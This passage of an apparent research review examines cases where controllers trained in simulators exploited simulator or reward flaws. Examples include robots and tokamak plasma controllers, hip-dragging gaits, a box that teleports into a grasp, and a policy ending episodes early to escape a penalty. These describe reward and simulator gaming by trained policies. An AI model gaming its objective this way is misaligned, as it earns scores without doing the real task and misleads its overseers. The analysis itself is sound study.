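Fewer cases have hardware evidence. One is the wall-sliding robots studied by Kadian and colleagues, and another, much older, involves sensor noise. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres wide. They measured how the real robot's sensors and motors behaved and built a simulator to match. Then they ran evolution with no simulated noise, with the measured amount, and with twice that amount.

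One task was to avoid obstacles. The score rewarded speed and penalised turning more to one side than the other, so a good controller would travel fast and fairly straight. The other task was to approach a lamp, with a higher score for staying closer to it. For each task and noise level, the researchers evolved five controllers and loaded them onto the real robot. They rated how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation, on a scale up to 10.

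| Simulated noise | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, approaching the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These averages are weak evidence by themselves, since each covers only five controllers, which the researchers scored by eye. Two individual controllers are more informative because the researchers worked out why they failed.

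One controller evolved in a simulation without noise, where it drove around the room forever by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never made exactly the same turn twice, so it drifted off its circuit. The controller ignored the sensors on one side, and the robot eventually hit things.

Another controller evolved in a simulation with too much noise, where it approached the lamp almost perfectly. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to drive the wheels. The exaggerated noise sometimes pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot moved forwards. This happened too rarely on the real robot, which jittered from side to side, made slow progress and occasionally backed into the rear wall.

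In both cases, the exploitation is documented, its mechanism is known, and a real robot provides the comparison. The cases show that adding noise to a simulator doesn't automatically make a controller more robust, because the controller can come to depend on the noise.

Jakobi and colleagues were fairly optimistic about simple robots, because every controller they transferred behaved at least somewhat as it had in simulation. They expected simulation to become less practical as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex. Since then, faster computers and better simulators have made simulation a standard way to train walking robots, such as Seo and colleagues' humanoids. Searches have also grown larger, which gives them more chances to find rare errors. Each of the 1995 runs tested 1,000 controllers, whereas the hide-and-seek agents played 380 million games before they learned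 to surf.

### Rewards written by a language model

A more recent case, *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), searched over rewards as well as policies. It used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. The system trained a policy on each reward and measured how well that policy did the task in simulation. It then gave the results to GPT-4, which wrote new versions of the best reward.

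This process optimises against the simulator at two levels. Training finds the policy that scores highest on a given reward function, and the outer search keeps the reward function whose policy performs best in simulation. Ma and colleagues warn that a robot can often raise its simulated performance by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. The search may therefore discard a reward function that penalises such behaviour in favour of one that does not.

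They tested this on a task in which the robot had to run at 2 metres a second. In one version, GPT-4 received only that goal. Its final reward was

exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25 × (change in commands) − 0.25 × (rotation of the body),

where v is the forward speed. Nothing in it concerns the height of the body or which parts touch the ground. The resulting policy ran at 1.83 metres a second in simulation, with three feet and its hip dragging along the floor. On the real robot it fell on its face at the starting line, and its measured speed was zero.

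In the other version, the researchers told GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot, and asked for a steady torso at a height of 34 centimetres and smooth leg movements. GPT-4 then wrote a reward that multiplied separate scores for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. Multiplying the scores makes it hard to make up for bad posture with speed. For instance, a torso 20 centimetres too low would reduce the reward by 63%. This policy reached 1.70 metres a second in simulation and 1.21 on the real robot. The researchers used no domain randomisation for either policy, so that only the reward differed.

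Ma and colleagues say that the hip-dragging gait "exploits the simulation". The speeds support this claim, because the policy that was faster in simulation was slower on the real robot, although the simulated speeds differed by only 0.13 metres a second. This is documented exploitation, but the explanation is less complete than for the Khepera because the researchers didn't identify which error in the physics made the gait work. The error may have been in the simulated contact at the hip, or the gait may have needed more precision than the real motors could provide.

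The case also has features of both a faulty reward and a faulty simulator. It resembles the flipped brick in that the researchers fixed it by changing the reward. But flipping the brick would have earned the reward in reality too, while the hip-dragging robot could not run at all outside the simulator. An accurate simulator would have shown the robot falling during training, and the original reward would then have favoured a different gait.

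The same project includes examples of the weaker grades of evidence. For a robot hand that had to spin a cube, the researchers told GPT-4 to aim for a slow rotation because simulator errors could produce extreme readings of the cube's speed. This is anticipated exploitation, since a policy with an uncapped reward for speed might have scored higher by triggering those errors.

In two other experiments, GPT-4 chose how widely to vary the simulated physics with little or no guidance. In each, 15 of the 16 resulting policies made the real Go1 move jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately tripped the protection circuit that cuts power to its motors. The policies' commands clearly exceeded what the hardware could handle. No comparison shows whether those commands had raised the policies' scores in simulation, so the failures are best treated as a mismatch between the simulator and the robot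 rather than exploitation.

Large simulator errors don't always lead to exploitation. Ma and colleagues also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, using a simulator that treated the soft, bouncy ball as rigid. The robot stayed on the ball for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation and 15.4 seconds in the laboratory. The two tests were not equally hard, because the simulator varied the physics and disturbed the robot, while in the laboratory a person loosely held a strap that helped keep the robot from falling. Even so, the policy had learned to balance in a way that didn't depend on the ball being rigid.

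### Recent failures of legged robots

Robots trained in simulation still fall over in 2026, but a fall alone is weak evidence that a controller exploited its simulator. Singh documented exploitation of a simulator learned from data for the four-legged ANYmal D, with a physics engine as the reference. Papers on humanoids that use conventional simulators more often describe an ordinary gap between simulation and reality. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes most transfer failures to motor behaviour and communication delays, and adds that poor models of ground contact make walking significantly worse.

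*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) gives an example with Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics. The researchers wanted to use data from the real robot to correct their simulator and then improve the policy. Whenever they commanded the real robot to walk backwards under the original policy, it became unstable and fell. Policies that they refined in the corrected simulator failed in the same way.

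The falls were poor data for correcting the simulator because an unstable robot can fall in many ways, and the recordings contained no successful backward walking for the simulator to match. The researchers found that the corrected simulator could agree well with the recordings while the underlying gap between it and the real robot remained. Their results don't show that Digit's policy benefited from the simulator's errors.

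## What happened when controllers trained on plasma physics codes ran a tokamak?

Controllers trained on plasma simulators have worked on real tokamaks, sometimes from the first discharge. Their designers worried about exploitation and took precautions, so most of what fusion researchers have published on the subject concerns exploitation they anticipated. The closest thing to a documented case is a small one from 2023, in which a policy with half its predecessor's error in simulation had a larger error on the real tokamak.

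### How coils shape a plasma

A tokamak holds a ring of plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles. Some coils create a magnetic field that runs the long way round the ring, and an electric current through the plasma adds a field that loops around it the short way. The learned controllers drive the remaining coils, which push and pull on the plasma to set its position and shape. Some of these coils also keep the current in the plasma flowing, much as one winding of a transformer drives current in the other.

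The plasma quickly settles into a balance between the magnetic force, which squeezes it, and its pressure, which pushes outwards:

J × B = ∇p

Here J is the density of electric current, B is the magnetic field and ∇p describes how steeply the pressure changes from place to place. A tokamak looks much the same all the way round, so physicists need only solve for one vertical slice through the ring. The force balance then becomes the *Grad–Shafranov equation* for the magnetic flux ψ at each point inside the plasma:

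R ∂/∂R (1/R · ∂ψ/∂R) + ∂²ψ/∂Z² = −μ₀R² dp/dψ − F dF/dψ

R is the distance from the machine's central axis, Z is the height, μ₀ is a constant, and F is R times the strength of the magnetic field that runs the long way around the machine. Lines of equal flux form nested loops, like contours around a hill, and the outermost closed loop is the plasma's edge. An *X-point* is a point where a line of equal flux crosses itself. Operators use X-points to direct escaping heat and particles to a chosen part of the vessel.

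The equation gives the plasma's shape once p and F are specified as functions of ψ, but it doesn't determine those functions. They depend on how heat and current spread through the plasma, which is much harder to model.

Tall plasmas hold heat better than round ones, but they are vertically unstable. The coils that stretch the plasma also pull it further off centre once it starts to drift, and a controller may have only milliseconds to stop it.

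### The first learned controller on TCV

Degrave and colleagues used TCV, a Swiss tokamak with a vessel 1.5 metres high. Every tenth of a millisecond, their policy reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets a voltage for each of the 19 coils. It replaces several conventional controllers and the program that normally reconstructs the plasma's shape during a discharge.

Their simulator, FGE, solves the Grad–Shafranov equation but does not model how heating changes the plasma's internal profiles. It represents those profiles with simple polynomials that depend on the plasma's total current, its pressure and how sharply its current peaks at the centre. Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a talk on behalf of the team, added that the code omits magnetic materials and any currents just outside the plasma's edge.

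To allow for some of the differences between the simulator and the real tokamak, the researchers varied the pressure, the peaking of the current and the plasma's electrical resistance between episodes, within ranges taken from past experiments. The policy was not given these values. The simulated sensors and power supplies also had delays, noise and voltage offsets.

The reward combined several goals, such as reaching the right plasma current and keeping the plasma's edge close to the desired outline. Each goal was scored from 0 to 1, and the scores were combined in a way that favoured improving the worst one. A second of perfect control was worth 100 points. Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

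On the TCV tokamak, a conventional controller formed each plasma and then handed control to the policy. In the first demonstration, the policy raised the plasma's current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 centimetres and created an X-point. Errors averaged 0.62 kiloamperes in current and 0.75 centimetres in shape, within the 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres the team considered acceptable. Another policy controlled a very tall plasma in which uncorrected drift would have nearly tripled every seven control steps. A third kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second.

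Degrave and colleagues report no case in which a policy exploited FGE and then failed on TCV. They also report no comparison on the real machine of policies from earlier and later stages of training, so a small exploit could have gone unnoticed.

### Keeping the policy away from bad physics

The team's main precaution, learned-region avoidance, works in four steps:

1. Physicists identify states that the simulator represents badly.
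2. They write rules that a program can check, such as a limit on a current or a distance.
3. If the simulated plasma breaks a rule, the episode ends at once and the policy receives a large negative reward.
4. Over many episodes, the policy learns to turn away before it reaches the limit.

In milder cases, the designers lower the reward in a region without ending the episode.

Felici gave three examples of conditions that end an episode: a current exceeds its limit, the plasma strays too far from its target, or FGE's solver fails to find a solution. The last condition directly protects against exploitation, because a failed solver's output may not describe any possible plasma, and a policy could otherwise earn reward for it.

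The penalty has to be large because the policy heavily discounts the future. With γ = 0.99 and 10,000 steps a second, an event 30 milliseconds away counts for only 5% of its full value. Ending the episode then would reduce the policy's discounted return by at most 0.05 points through lost reward, whereas a penalty of, say, 100 points would reduce it by about 5. A large penalty therefore encourages the policy to turn away earlier.

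The team used the same method for a fault in TCV's power supplies. When the current in a coil changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage, the supply can stick and deliver no current for some time. This was hard to model, so the researchers reduced the policy's reward in simulation when coil currents were close to zero. The policy learned to command a high voltage so that the current crossed zero quickly, which kept the real supplies from sticking.

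All of this is evidence that the designers anticipated exploitation. The rules cover only known errors, and a disturbance could still push a real plasma into a region where the policy has had little training. Degrave and colleagues warn that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and recommend a separate protection system for any machine that can't tolerate them.

Brendan Tracey, another member of Degrave's team, described some of the earlier work in a 2023 talk. Deployment "mostly just worked", but the team had to revise the reward several times to get stable plasmas, and had to upgrade the simulator before it had a successful policy. One public change to the simulator was for the experiment with two plasmas, where the team replaced a model of the plasma current designed for steady conditions with one that follows rapid changes better. Tracey doesn't explain in his slides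 how the unsuccessful policies failed, so those policies could have exploited the simulator or just suffered from its inaccuracy.

### What a loosely specified goal leaves open

In one experiment, the team tasked a policy only with holding the plasma's position and current. The policy made the plasma almost round, which removed the vertical instability.

The real plasma also became round and stable, so this was not simulator exploitation. Whether it was specification gaming depends on what the researchers wanted. If they just wanted a steady plasma, it was good engineering, because a plasma that is stable by itself is safer than one that needs constant correction. If they had wanted a plasma that holds heat well but forgot to specify that, the policy would have met the stated goal by avoiding the hard part of the job. Degrave and colleagues regarded the round plasma as a good solution. They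 prefer to specify as little as possible so that the policy can find its own method.

The policies' use of the coils is a better example of specification gaming. TCV has two sets of *ohmic* coils, whose main job is to drive the plasma's current. When the reward didn't include a term for keeping the currents in both sets similar, policies tended to use other coils in place of one of them. This controlled the plasma, as FGE correctly predicted, but it put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure that the original reward didn't penalize. The team then added a reward for keeping the two currents close together.

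### When better simulation scores stopped helping

Tracey, Michi and colleagues tried to make the TCV policies more accurate in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023). The existing reward gave the maximum score for shape once the error fell to 5 millimetres, so there was little incentive to reduce it further. The new reward gave the maximum score only for a perfect match, and the score fell to 0.1 at an error of 2.5 centimetres instead of 5.

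Researchers compared three policies on the simple task of holding a plasma steady for one second. The "updated" policy used the older style of reward with improved training software.

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Previous | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Updated | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Updated, with stricter reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The first improvement cut the error by 49% in simulation and 42% on the machine. The second cut it by another 49% in simulation, but the error on the machine rose by 24%, which is the kind of reversal that the test for exploitation is designed to detect.

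Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance, which was near the edge of the range used in training, caused the error. The error started small and grew during the discharge, which would happen if the effects of unusual resistance accumulated. If they are right, the simulator included conditions close to the real ones, but training with the stricter reward favoured accuracy in more typical conditions.

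The case counts as documented exploitation, but the evidence is weak. Each TCV figure comes from one discharge, and the last two differ by less than 2 millimetres, while reconstructions of the plasma's edge are typically accurate to about 1 centimetre. The comparison still has some value because a constant reconstruction error would affect both discharges alike, and Degrave and colleagues had found that one policy performed similarly in two discharges. A more convincing test would be to train with a wider range of resistance and see whether the stricter reward then helped on the machine.

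In a harder task, the policy had to bring two X-points close together, a configuration called a *snowflake*. Compared with an earlier policy, a stricter reward cut the X-point error from 3.46 to 0.27 centimetres in simulation and from 3.66 to 1.74 on TCV, so much of the gain was real. But the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover, and the TCV error covers only the time before the policy lost control. One disruption isn't enough to tell whether the stricter reward made the policy less stable.

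Tracey and colleagues also wanted to remove small, persistent errors in the plasma's current. Degrave and colleagues had suggested using a *recurrent* policy, which has a memory of earlier measurements, but warned that it might overspecialise to the simulator. For example, the simulated plasma's resistance stays constant throughout an episode. A policy with memory could work out this resistance early and then rely on it, but a real plasma's resistance can change. Tracey's team instead gave a policy without memory one extra input, the average error in the current so far. This greatly reduced the persistent error in simulation.

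Making training faster created another opportunity for exploitation. FGE needed about two seconds to compute each step, so an episode of 10,000 steps took more than five hours. The team therefore ran some copies of the simulator on only the middle or end of a discharge, starting from a plasma state they had calculated separately. With three of these "chunks", training reached 96 points in about 10 hours instead of 40.

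But the coil currents at the start of a chunk need not match those at the end of the previous one. A policy could therefore learn to drive the currents toward their limits, because they would reset before reaching them. Some copies of the simulator still ran complete episodes, where this trick would fail, and the researchers saw no sign of it in simulation or on TCV. This is another case of anticipated exploitation, although the opportunity came from the training schedule rather than the plasma physics.

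### Later controllers in the United States and China

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the DIII-D tokamak. Their policy controls 18 coils and sends commands 4,000 times a second. They trained it on NSFsim, a simulator that also models how heat spreads through the plasma, so the temperature could change during an episode.

This addition introduced its own mismatch, because the researchers left out external heating to save computing time, so the simulated plasma cooled during each episode. On the real machine, which heated the plasma with particle beams, one of the first policies kept the plasma's centre in place but let its outer edge move much closer to the wall. Errors in shape and position generally grew with the plasma's pressure.

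To train the next policies, the team fixed the temperature and density profiles at measured shapes and scaled them by a random factor in each episode. These policies kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 centimetres of its target and its centre within 1 centimetre. Changes in heating power no longer visibly affected the plasma's centre or X-point.

The simplified simulation probably worked better because its plasma stayed hot, but the newer policies also trained on more starting states from past experiments, which may also have helped. Nothing suggests that the first policies earned extra reward from the cooling, so this is a mismatch between the simulator and the tokamak, not exploitation. The height of the X-point remained the weakest result, with an error of about 4 centimetres. Subbotin and colleagues blame the simulator for most of the remaining error. The X-point is sensitive to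 the current near the plasma's edge, which they did not control during training.

Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, tested a newer policy in a second, independent simulator and on DIII-D. In one discharge, the X-point error was 1.0 centimetre in the training simulator, 2.8 in the second and 6.9 on the machine, but the average shape error was smaller on the machine than in either simulator.

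The researchers suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings may contain a constant offset. This wouldn't affect the conventional controller, which relies on a reconstruction program whose calibration compensates for the offset, but the learned policy reads the raw signals. If the offset exists, any policy reading those signals would face the same mismatch. Testing in a second simulator wouldn't reveal the problem if that simulator also left out the offset.

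In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, Wang and Wang trained a policy on a very simple model that treats the plasma as rigid, then ran it on EAST, a superconducting tokamak in China. The policy quickly reduced the errors, but after 2.06 seconds the current in one coil exceeded 12.5 kiloamperes, a limit that was not included in training, and the protection system ended the discharge.

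Their reward penalised abrupt changes in the commands but contained no term for the size of the coil currents. The simulated episodes also lasted only two seconds, so the policy would not have been penalised for a slow build-up that became a problem just after that. Ending episodes when the coils reached their limits, as the TCV team did, might have prevented the failure if the episodes had been longer. It is not clear that the high current improved the policy's score, so the evidence doesn't show that the policy exploited the simulator.

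Wang and Wang got a complete discharge by filtering out slow changes in the X-point signal before it reached the policy, but the filtering raised the error in the magnetic field at the X-point from 2.1 to 7.1 millitesla.

Xing and colleagues had fewer problems with the narrower task of controlling vertical position on EXL-50U. They built their simulator from a physics model and reconstructions of real discharges, and compared the policy with two conventional controllers in simulation before using it on the machine. In seven discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres. The policy was about as accurate as the machine's usual controller and used the actuators less. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes a controller trained on a model fitted entirely to data, without physics equations.

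## What goes wrong when the simulator is itself learned from data?

Recordings of competent controllers contain few failures, so a simulator fitted to them may not predict failures. In the most closely studied case, policies that almost never fell in their learned simulators fell every time when run in a physics engine. Controllers trained in learned simulators have had more success on real tokamaks, and most of the failures reported there have explanations other than exploitation.

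### How prediction errors grow

The learned simulator Singh audited, the Robotic World Model, is a neural network. It takes the last 32 states and joint commands of the ANYmal D robot and predicts how the state will change over the next 0.02 seconds. To simulate a longer movement, the program adds that change to the current state and uses the result as input for the next prediction. A series of these predictions is called a *rollout*.

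Every prediction adds a new error and also carries forward the errors already in its input. Suppose that each new error has size δ, that all the errors push in the same direction, and that each step multiplies the existing error by a. After n steps the total error is

δ(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹).

If a is 1, a 100-step rollout ends with 100 times the one-step error. If a is larger, old errors grow as new ones are added, which is known as *compounding error*. If a is smaller, old errors shrink toward zero.

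The training method affects a. In simulators that Singh trained to predict one step ahead, a small error grew at a rate of 0.61 per second. In simulators trained on eight of their own predictions in a row, it shrank at 0.43 per second. These rates correspond to values of a of about 1.012 and 0.991, so the sum after 100 steps is about 190δ in the first case and 70δ in the second. On recordings kept out of training, the simulators trained one step ahead were slightly more accurate after one step but had 2.6 times the error of the others after 100 steps, so a test of one-step accuracy alone would have favored the simulators that were worse over longer runs.

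Even the better training method left large errors. Over two seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 metres, the model's predicted position was off by 0.51 metres on average. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave a smaller error of 0.45 metres.

*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* reports the same problem in a learned simulator of the plasma in HL-3, a tokamak in China. It describes a remedy called scheduled sampling, in which training begins with recorded data as the input at every step and gradually replaces it with the network's own predictions. Together with three other techniques, this cut the average prediction error by at least 58.8% compared with standard training.

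Compounding error affects rollouts under any controller, so it counts as exploitation only if it raises a policy's score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Under a looser definition of exploitation, it also derives a safe horizon, a rollout length within which exploitation can be avoided.

### Recordings with few failures

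Machines mostly run under controllers that work, and engineers often discard the rest of the data. The HL-3 team selected 832 successful discharges, each with a steady phase of at least half a second. Sonker and colleagues trained only on the steady, high-performance part of each DIII-D discharge. The recording released with the Robotic World Model covers 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground, with about twenty speed and turning commands. The robot never falls, and a thigh touches the ground in only one of the 10,000 rows.

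A network fitted only to a recording of a robot walking without falling has no examples of falls to learn from. When a policy tries a posture that would topple the real robot, the network is likely to predict motion similar to the walking in its data. The simulated robot stays up and keeps earning reward, so training reinforces the posture.

The problem also affects robots that handle objects. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested how faithfully seven learned simulators reproduce these robots' failures, including on real tasks performed by a Unitree G1 humanoid, and found substantial gaps. Such gaps can make a policy look ready for use even when small changes to the scene would cause it to fail.

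*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes another project with the G1, in which researchers trained a policy to grab a box. The policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and the simulated box then teleported into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and used recordings of what happened to correct the simulator. This is an unusually clear case of exploitation, because they identified the false prediction that produced the reward and showed that the corrected simulator no longer made it.

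### Robots that fell only outside their simulator

Singh, an independent researcher, started with the Robotic World Model's released code, the 200-second recording and one trained simulator. Singh rebuilt the network, confirmed that it matched the released code exactly, and trained new simulators on about 8,000 transitions (single steps from one state to the next) from the recording. The published system learned from 6 million transitions, according to its developers.

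Policies then trained in these simulators, with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel. Singh built a separate model of the robot in the MuJoCo physics engine as a reference for evaluating the policies. The developers' own walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the reference model, which suggests that the model was good enough for a competent gait to succeed in it.

A policy trained in the released simulator fell in 10% of its physics episodes. Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80, although their average returns in simulation (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79) were higher than the first policy's 2.07. When Singh ran the failing policies in the rebuilt simulators, at most about one of 512 episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall.

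Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true sequence of states leading up to a fall, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The failing policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released simulator.

Singh calls this model exploitation, and the evidence supports that description. The policies succeeded in simulation but not in the reference evaluation, and the lack of falls in the data plausibly explains why. The higher returns are weaker evidence, because each policy's return came from a different simulator. The rebuilt simulators also lacked the uncertainty penalty used with the released one, which could have affected the comparison. A stronger test would be to score both kinds of policy in the same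 simulator, or to add falls to the data and check whether the policies then learn to walk.

### A penalty that made walking unprofitable

Singh tried broader data, but other problems obscured the result. The new dataset contained 6 million transitions from the MuJoCo model. Just over half came from the developers' policy, a quarter from an earlier experiment's policies, many of which fell, and the rest from very noisy or random movement.

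The simulators trained on these data used the uncertainty penalty. Their networks each have five output heads that make separate predictions. Disagreement among the heads measures uncertainty, and the training program subtracts it from the reward. This is meant to keep the policy close to familiar states.

In the released simulator, disagreement was good at ranking predictions by reliability. Its rank correlation with the actual error after 100 steps was 0.90. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

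The size of the disagreement also varied between simulators. The heads disagreed by an average of 0.46 when the developers' policy walked in the released simulator, and by 1.08 to 2.04 in the simulators trained from scratch on MuJoCo data. The same penalty weight therefore subtracted two to four times as much from the reward in the simulators trained from scratch.

If the penalty per step exceeds the reward, a policy can do best by ending the episode early. For example, if walking earns 1 point per step and the penalty is 1.5, an episode of 228 steps scores −114 and an episode of one step scores −0.5. In the simulator trained on 6 million transitions, episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 over 2,000 updates because the policy learned to end them immediately. It never learned to walk.

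This is closer to specification gaming than to simulator exploitation, because the policy gained by escaping a badly scaled penalty in the training score. Singh also found that the program used to train these simulators had mistakenly given too little weight to some important measurements, such as body tilt, and processed only about a tenth of the data. The experiment therefore can't show whether examples of falling would have prevented the earlier failures.

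### More accurate simulators, worse policies

Singh next asked whether a simulator's prediction accuracy indicates how well policies trained in it will walk. The first attempt compared the released simulator with eight compressed copies, and showed that average return in the physics engine was a faulty outcome measure. Policies trained in the two most heavily damaged copies stood still and ignored every command. Because they never fell, their average return ranked third and fourth out of nine, just ahead of a copy whose policies could walk.

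Singh replaced the return with a walking score. At each step before a fall, the score is

exp(−[(error in speed)² + (error in turning rate)²] / 0.25),

and every step after a fall scores zero. Standing still averages 0.069, while the developers' policy averages 0.942. The original fault was in the evaluation, so correcting the simulators' physics would not have removed it.

In the second attempt, Singh trained the released simulator a little further on data from the MuJoCo model, saving copies along the way. This should have improved its predictions of the physics in which the policies would be tested. All 18 copies tested had lower errors than the original simulator at one and eight steps ahead, but only two had lower errors at 100 steps.

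But 13 of the 18 copies failed. A copy failed if most of the policies trained in it had walking scores below 0.15. At the original learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, three of the four copies that had received five adjustments still produced walking policies. All eight copies that had received 20 or 80 adjustments failed. The three copies with the lowest one-step error were all among the failures.

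The most successful check was to run a trusted policy inside each simulator before training a new policy. Singh used the developers' walking policy and recorded how well it followed commands and how much the five heads disagreed. These two measures ranked the 19 simulators (the 18 copies and the original) in nearly the same order as the walking scores of the policies trained in them, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.79. Prediction errors one and eight steps ahead partly reversed that order.

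The same check had exposed a problem with a simulator trained from scratch on the 6 million transitions. This simulator predicted the test physics better than the released one did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But the developers' policy, which could walk in the physics engine, fell in 39% of its episodes in the simulator trained from scratch and in none in the released one. The simulator trained from scratch erred in the opposite direction, predicting falls that should not have happened.

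A trusted policy may work as a test only because all 19 simulators were versions of one original. Each further adjustment moved a copy away from the simulator associated with that policy, and the test may measure only this distance. The test also requires a policy that already works, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

The 13 failures also may not all be cases of exploitation. Singh doesn't know why more accurate simulators produced worse policies. The policies may have exploited errors that appear only far from the recorded data. Or the heads' predictions may have differed more after the extra training, so that walking was penalized too heavily. Most of the failed policies fell over, but two from the same copy stayed upright almost all the time and still walked badly.

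The audit covered one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh tested nothing on hardware. The physics engine had its own errors, and the policies received only 500 training updates because everything ran on a 2017 laptop. Even the best policy in the compression study fell in at least 31% of episodes. Singh worked alone, with AI assistance, and nobody has independently reproduced the results. However, Singh fixed many of the decision rules in advance and published nine withdrawn claims, which makes selective reporting less of a concern.

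### Broader data for a simulated tokamak

*From Forecasting to Feedback* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) varied the training data more systematically. The researchers trained simulators on runs of FGE, the plasma code used to train the TCV controllers, and also used FGE as the reference for evaluation. They had adjusted FGE to match a discharge on the EXL-50U tokamak. The study was partly motivated by a discharge in which the plasma drifted after a learned controller took over from a conventional one.

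They collected four datasets. Two kept the plasma's physical parameters fixed, and two varied them between runs. Within each pair, one kept the target plasma current constant, and the other changed it during the run. For each dataset, they trained simulators on 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 runs.

More data helped the simulator with the narrowest training data only under familiar conditions. When every training run had fixed physics and a steady target, going from 500 to 5,000 runs cut the prediction error from 0.345 to 0.135 on new runs of the same kind, but raised the average error on the other three kinds from 0.960 to 1.060. A team that tested the simulator only on data like its training data would have seen steady improvement. When both the physics and the target varied in training, the average error across all four kinds of run fell with every increase in data.

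The researchers then trained two policies in each of the four simulators built from 5,000 runs, one normally and the other with random noise added to its actions. They tested each policy in FGE under six conditions: three current targets, each with normal and altered physics. A complete test lasted 400 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

| Training data | Average prediction error | Tests completed | Average share of test completed | Tests completed after practice with noise |
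|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics, steady target | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Varied physics, steady target | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 3 of 6 |
| Fixed physics, changing target | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 1 of 6 |
| Varied physics, changing target | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 1 of 6 |

The simulator with by far the lowest prediction error did not produce the policy that lasted longest. Its policy failed after 173 steps in one condition, whereas the only policy failure for the simulator trained on varied physics and a steady target came at step 377. But each row covers only two policies and a single test per condition, so the order of the last three rows could be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven because only the simulators trained on varied physics received the physical parameters as an extra input.

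Adding noise to the actions during training made the results much worse. Policies trained without noise completed 19 of 24 tests, while those trained with it completed 5, all of which the other policies also completed. Engineers often add noise to help a policy tolerate disturbances. Shi and colleagues tried only one noise setting, so their result doesn't show that noise is harmful in general. They also don't explain the failures. The policies may have come to depend on the noise, like the Khepera controller that needed it to approach a lamp, or the noise may have made the task harder to learn.

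Shi and colleagues suggest that limited data can permit exploitation, but their experiment doesn't isolate this effect. They did not compare earlier and later versions of a policy or identify a false prediction that earned reward. They also did not determine whether the failed tests ended because of the current, the plasma's shape or the limits of the coils.

All five failures among the normally trained policies occurred under normal physics, and all 12 tests under altered physics succeeded. This is the opposite of what one would expect if unfamiliar physics were the main problem. The failures are therefore best treated as a mismatch between the learned simulators and FGE, with exploitation as one possible cause.

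### Learned simulators on real tokamaks

Physicists use learned simulators when they can't model a plasma well enough from equations. One example is the *rampdown*, the phase at the end of a discharge when operators reduce the plasma's current and energy. The plasma changes quickly then and can become unstable in several ways.

*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau et al., 2025) describes a simulator built from 311 past discharges. Only five were near the high-performance conditions the researchers wanted to control, and none of those five had completed its rampdown. To make up for the lack of data, the researchers combined neural networks with simple equations for the plasma's energy and density. For example, one network could adjust the predicted rate of energy loss only within a limited range.

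The policy planned the plasma's current, height, width and heating in advance, without reacting to measurements, and operators then programmed the plan into the machine. The reward favoured a fast rampdown. It penalised a plan for exceeding certain stability limits, but only if the plan broke a limit in more than 5% of simulated cases.

The first plans assumed that the machine would keep the gap between the plasma and the inner wall exactly as planned. In shot 81751, the gap was slightly different. The plasma's vertical instability began to grow about ten times faster, and the discharge ended in a disruption.

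Wang and colleagues added random gap errors to the simulator and trained again. The new plan shrank the plasma less, which kept it closer to the outer wall, where the wall helps to stabilise it. A later discharge, shot 82875, had similar gap errors but almost no increase in instability. With no gap error, the earlier plan was more stable than the new one.

Apart from the teleporting box, this hardware failure comes closest to exploitation of any in this section. The simulator left out gap errors, so it did not penalize a plan that depended on a perfect gap. When the researchers added these errors, training produced a safer plan. The evidence is incomplete because they also retrained the simulator on new data and compared only one discharge of each kind. A person designing a rampdown by hand could have overlooked the same errors.

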